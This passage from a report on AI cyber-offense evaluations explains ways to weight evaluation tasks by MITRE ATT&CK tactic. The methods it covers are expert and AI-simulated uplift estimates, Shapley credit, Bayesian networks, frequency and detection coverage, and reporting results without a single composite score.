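The researchers used experts simulated by an AI model for the other eight scenarios, and compared them with the human experts on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' estimates of success rates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated estimates are therefore more useful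 for comparing tactics than for predicting losses, although this evidence comes from only one scenario.

The researchers combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considers plausible, and multiplies the values to get one possible yearly loss. Repeating this many times shows how likely different losses are, based on the experts' estimates. This is better than multiplying best guesses because it shows how uncertain the result is, but it can't correct an error that all the experts share.

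With the AI models of late 2025, expected harm was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios and lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates for attacks without AI, which removed some very high values and lowered the average. Part of the fall may therefore come from how they expressed uncertainty rather than from any effect of AI.

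No single factor explained most of the uplift across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor, partly because the simulated experts expected attackers to worry about the police and to lack infrastructure. The experts made their estimates before the wave of automated attacks with ARTEX, which suggests that they may have underestimated attack volume.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider the results more useful for comparisons and setting priorities. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, so the phishing estimates depend on extrapolating from other skills. The models also leave out any improvement in defences.

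### Dividing the uplift among tactics

The researchers also calculated how much each tactic contributed to the change in an attack's success rate. They used Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method averages how much each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could be added.

Suppose an attack has two steps, and AI raises the success rate of the first from 50% to 75% and of the second from 20% to 40%. The attack's success rate rises from 10% to 30%. If the first step improves first, it adds 5 percentage points and the second adds 15. In the opposite order, each adds 10. Averaged over the two orders, the first step accounts for 7.5 of the 20 points and the second for 12.5.

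The researchers used logarithms, so the order makes no difference, and the two steps get 37% and 63% of the credit, almost the same split. Some tactics had lower success rates with AI, which makes their credit negative. The researchers therefore divided each tactic's credit by the sum of the credits' absolute values. Credits of 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2 become 40%, 40% and −20%.

Five tactics, including Execution and Initial Access, had the most influence overall, but the researchers found no consistent pattern across the scenarios. Initial Access, for example, was among the most important tactics in many scenarios but had a negative value in others. The researchers suspect the narrower ranges from the simulated experts may again be the cause.

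These percentages would make poor weights for three reasons. First, they show how the change is divided but not how large it is. Execution could get 40% of the credit both in an attack that AI makes three times as successful and in one that it barely affects, so averaging the percentages across scenarios would treat the two alike. Second, a tactic gets 0% if the scenario doesn't include it, but also if it was so reliable that nobody estimated AI's effect on it. Third, if an evaluator used Initial Access's negative value as a weight, adding a task on that tactic would lower a suite's coverage.

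The models also work mainly at the level of tactics, while evaluators usually choose tasks by technique. As a compromise, evaluators could use estimates of uplift to divide the weight among tactics, and frequency to divide each tactic's share among its techniques. If Initial Access got 40% of the weight and attackers used phishing three times as often as exploits, phishing would get 30% and exploits 10%.

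Using frequency to weight techniques within a tactic makes sense because those techniques are often alternatives, and frequency shows which ones attackers prefer. This approach would still fail if AI made exploits so easy to produce that attackers stopped phishing. The weights for the tactics themselves would also need better evidence than the Shapley results.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent how AI's effect depends on other conditions, whereas a fixed weight treats AI as equally helpful in all circumstances. The network consists of variables, each with several possible states, and arrows showing which variables influence others. Each state has a probability, and these probabilities change when new evidence arrives.

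Murray and colleagues use a fairly simple network in which each step depends on the previous one and on benchmark results. Jackson and colleagues propose broader networks that would also include defences, attackers' access to AI and other influences. In their phishing example, the chance that an employee opens a malicious email depends on an AI model's language skills and the company's email filter.

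They don't provide a tested model, so the probabilities in this example are invented:

| Email quality | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12% of employees open it | 2% |
| Expert | 50% | 10% |

Better writing raises the chance by 38 points if the filter is weak but by only 8 points if it is strong. If 60% of malicious emails are of expert quality and 70% of companies have a strong filter, the overall chance is about 15%. A new model that raised the share of expert emails to 90% would increase this to about 20%. If the share of expert emails stayed at 60% but 90% of companies had strong filters, the chance would fall to just under 10%. An evaluator can vary each input this way to find which matter most.

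Frequency data can enter the network as evidence without determining the result alone. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of imaginary cases, with more cases for more confident experts. Suppose an expert thinks that 2% of attacks use a technique, and the evaluator counts this opinion as 50 cases. If 50 real investigations then find no use of the technique, the combined estimate is 1 in 100, or 1%, instead of zero. The investigations should lower the estimate only if the investigators could have noticed the technique.

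Networks quickly need more probabilities than anyone can measure. A variable with five influences, each with three possible states, needs probabilities for 243 combinations. Experts would have to supply many of these. Jackson and colleagues warn that even the published data can be biased, because industry reports may exaggerate threats such as phishing to increase demand.

No standard method exists for turning an evaluation result into one of these probabilities. Jackson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated, personalised phishing emails. Emails written by human experts matched that rate, while ordinary phishing emails got 12%. The system would therefore get 4.5 times as many clicks for a criminal who now sends ordinary emails, but would only save time for an expert. The probabilities in the network have to differ between these attackers,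 even though the evaluation result is the same.

Jackson and colleagues recommend testing whether a network would have predicted known incidents, such as the GTG-1002 campaign, from the data available beforehand. Until a network passes tests like this, evaluators should use it to organise their assumptions and find gaps in the evidence, not to set precise weights.

### Frequency combined with thin detection

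*A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* adds a second criterion to frequency: how well defenders can detect each technique. It covers 44 attacker groups, malware families and campaigns that targeted healthcare. It measures detection by counting the types of data that ATT&CK lists as useful for spotting a technique, and treats two or fewer as thin coverage. Of 333 techniques, 42 reached the top priority level and 103 the second.

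Tool, the technique of obtaining software for an attack, is an example of thin coverage. It is among the most widely used techniques, but ATT&CK lists only one data source for it.

For AI uplift, though, weak detection can be a reason to give a technique either more or less weight. An AI model that learned a technique defenders rarely notice could do a lot of damage. But the technique may already work nearly every time, which would leave AI little room to improve its success rate. The number of data sources also doesn't show whether a particular company collects the data or acts on them.

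Combining the two criteria doesn't correct for missing data either. Reconnaissance techniques have the fewest data sources, averaging 0.67 compared with 5 for Exfiltration. Yet none reached the top two levels, because few reports link them to particular attackers. The paper attributes this to missing data and warns defenders not to treat these techniques as unimportant. Any method that requires a technique to be both common and hard to detect has the same problem, because the use of hard-to-detect techniques is difficult to count.

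The ranking contains errors. The text gives the number of attackers that used Web Protocols as eight, but a table gives it as 14. The technique belongs in the top level with either count because it has only two data sources, so broad levels can still be right when some counts are wrong. The same table places Web Shell, Scheduled Task and LSASS Memory in the top level, although none of them meets the paper's stated criteria. An evaluator who borrows the levels should first recalculate them.

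### Reporting results without a single weight

Two reasonable sets of weights can rank the same models in opposite orders. The suite below has tasks for four techniques, and all the numbers are invented. Each composite weight is the product of frequency, headroom, AI's expected effect and harm in millions of dollars, in that order.

| Technique | Frequency | Composite weight | Model A's success rate | Model B's success rate |
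|---|---|---|---|---|
| File and Directory Discovery | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.25 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.05 | 90% | 50% |
| Phishing | 0.30 | 0.30 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15 | 60% | 50% |
| Exploit Public-Facing Application | 0.20 | 0.20 × 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 0.40 | 10% | 60% |
| Search Victim-Owned Websites | 0 (not visible to the sources) | 0 | 20% | 80% |
| **Score with frequency weights** | | | **65%** | **52%** |
| **Score with composite weights** | | | **29%** | **57%** |

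Model A leads with frequency weights because it is good at network discovery, which accounts for half the weight. Model B leads with composite weights because exploiting public-facing applications accounts for two thirds. The choice of weights also affects which tasks developers would keep. Dropping the exploit tasks would reduce weighted coverage to 80% by frequency but to 33% by the composite. Dropping the discovery tasks would reduce it to 50% by frequency and 92% by the composite.

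Either ranking could reverse if the weights are wrong. The composite ranking would reverse if the exploit's weight were below 0.07 instead of 0.40, and the models would tie if each of the exploit's four factors had been overestimated by only about 55%. Model B would lead the frequency ranking too if searching the victim's websites, which can't be observed in the sources, had a weight above about 0.22. That would make it slightly more common than the exploit, which is plausible because attackers can do this kind of research in almost any attack.

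An evaluator should calculate the scores with several sets of weights: equal weights, frequencies from at least two sources, composite weights with each uncertain factor halved and doubled, and a minimum weight for techniques the sources would miss. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should report which assumption changed it instead of naming a winner. If one model does better on every technique, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights.

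The separate results are more informative than either score. Model A is much better at exploring a network and slightly better at phishing, while Model B is much better at exploits and at researching the target. Readers can apply their own weights to these results, so a bank worried about routine intrusions and an agency worried about new exploits could both use them.

A useful report would list the following for each tactic:

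- the number of tasks and attempts
- the success rate per attempt
- the frequency of the techniques tested, with its source and unit
- any evidence of how often attackers fail at this stage without AI
- which of these figures are unknown

Even a result for one tactic depends on how its techniques are combined. Phishing and exploits are both ways to get in. If their chances of success are independent and an attacker can try both, Model A gets in 64% of the time and Model B 80%. Averaging the two success rates would give 35% and 55%, making both models look much less capable. The report should therefore show the techniques separately wherever there are enough tasks.

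The main practical difficulty with reporting results by tactic is small samples. If a suite spreads 50 tasks evenly over 15 tactics, each tactic has only three or four, and solving one more task out of three raises that tactic's score by 33 percentage points. Repeating the same tasks gives more precise success rates for those tasks, but doesn't show how the model would do on others. Results by tactic also don't show whether a model can link the stages of an attack, so evaluators still need to test complete attacks.

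A company deciding whether to release a model may also need a yes-or-no answer, which a table doesn't provide. It could set limits for particular tactics and for complete attacks before testing begins. This would prevent it from choosing favourable weights afterwards, and a model's poor performance on common techniques couldn't cancel out a dangerous result on a rare one.
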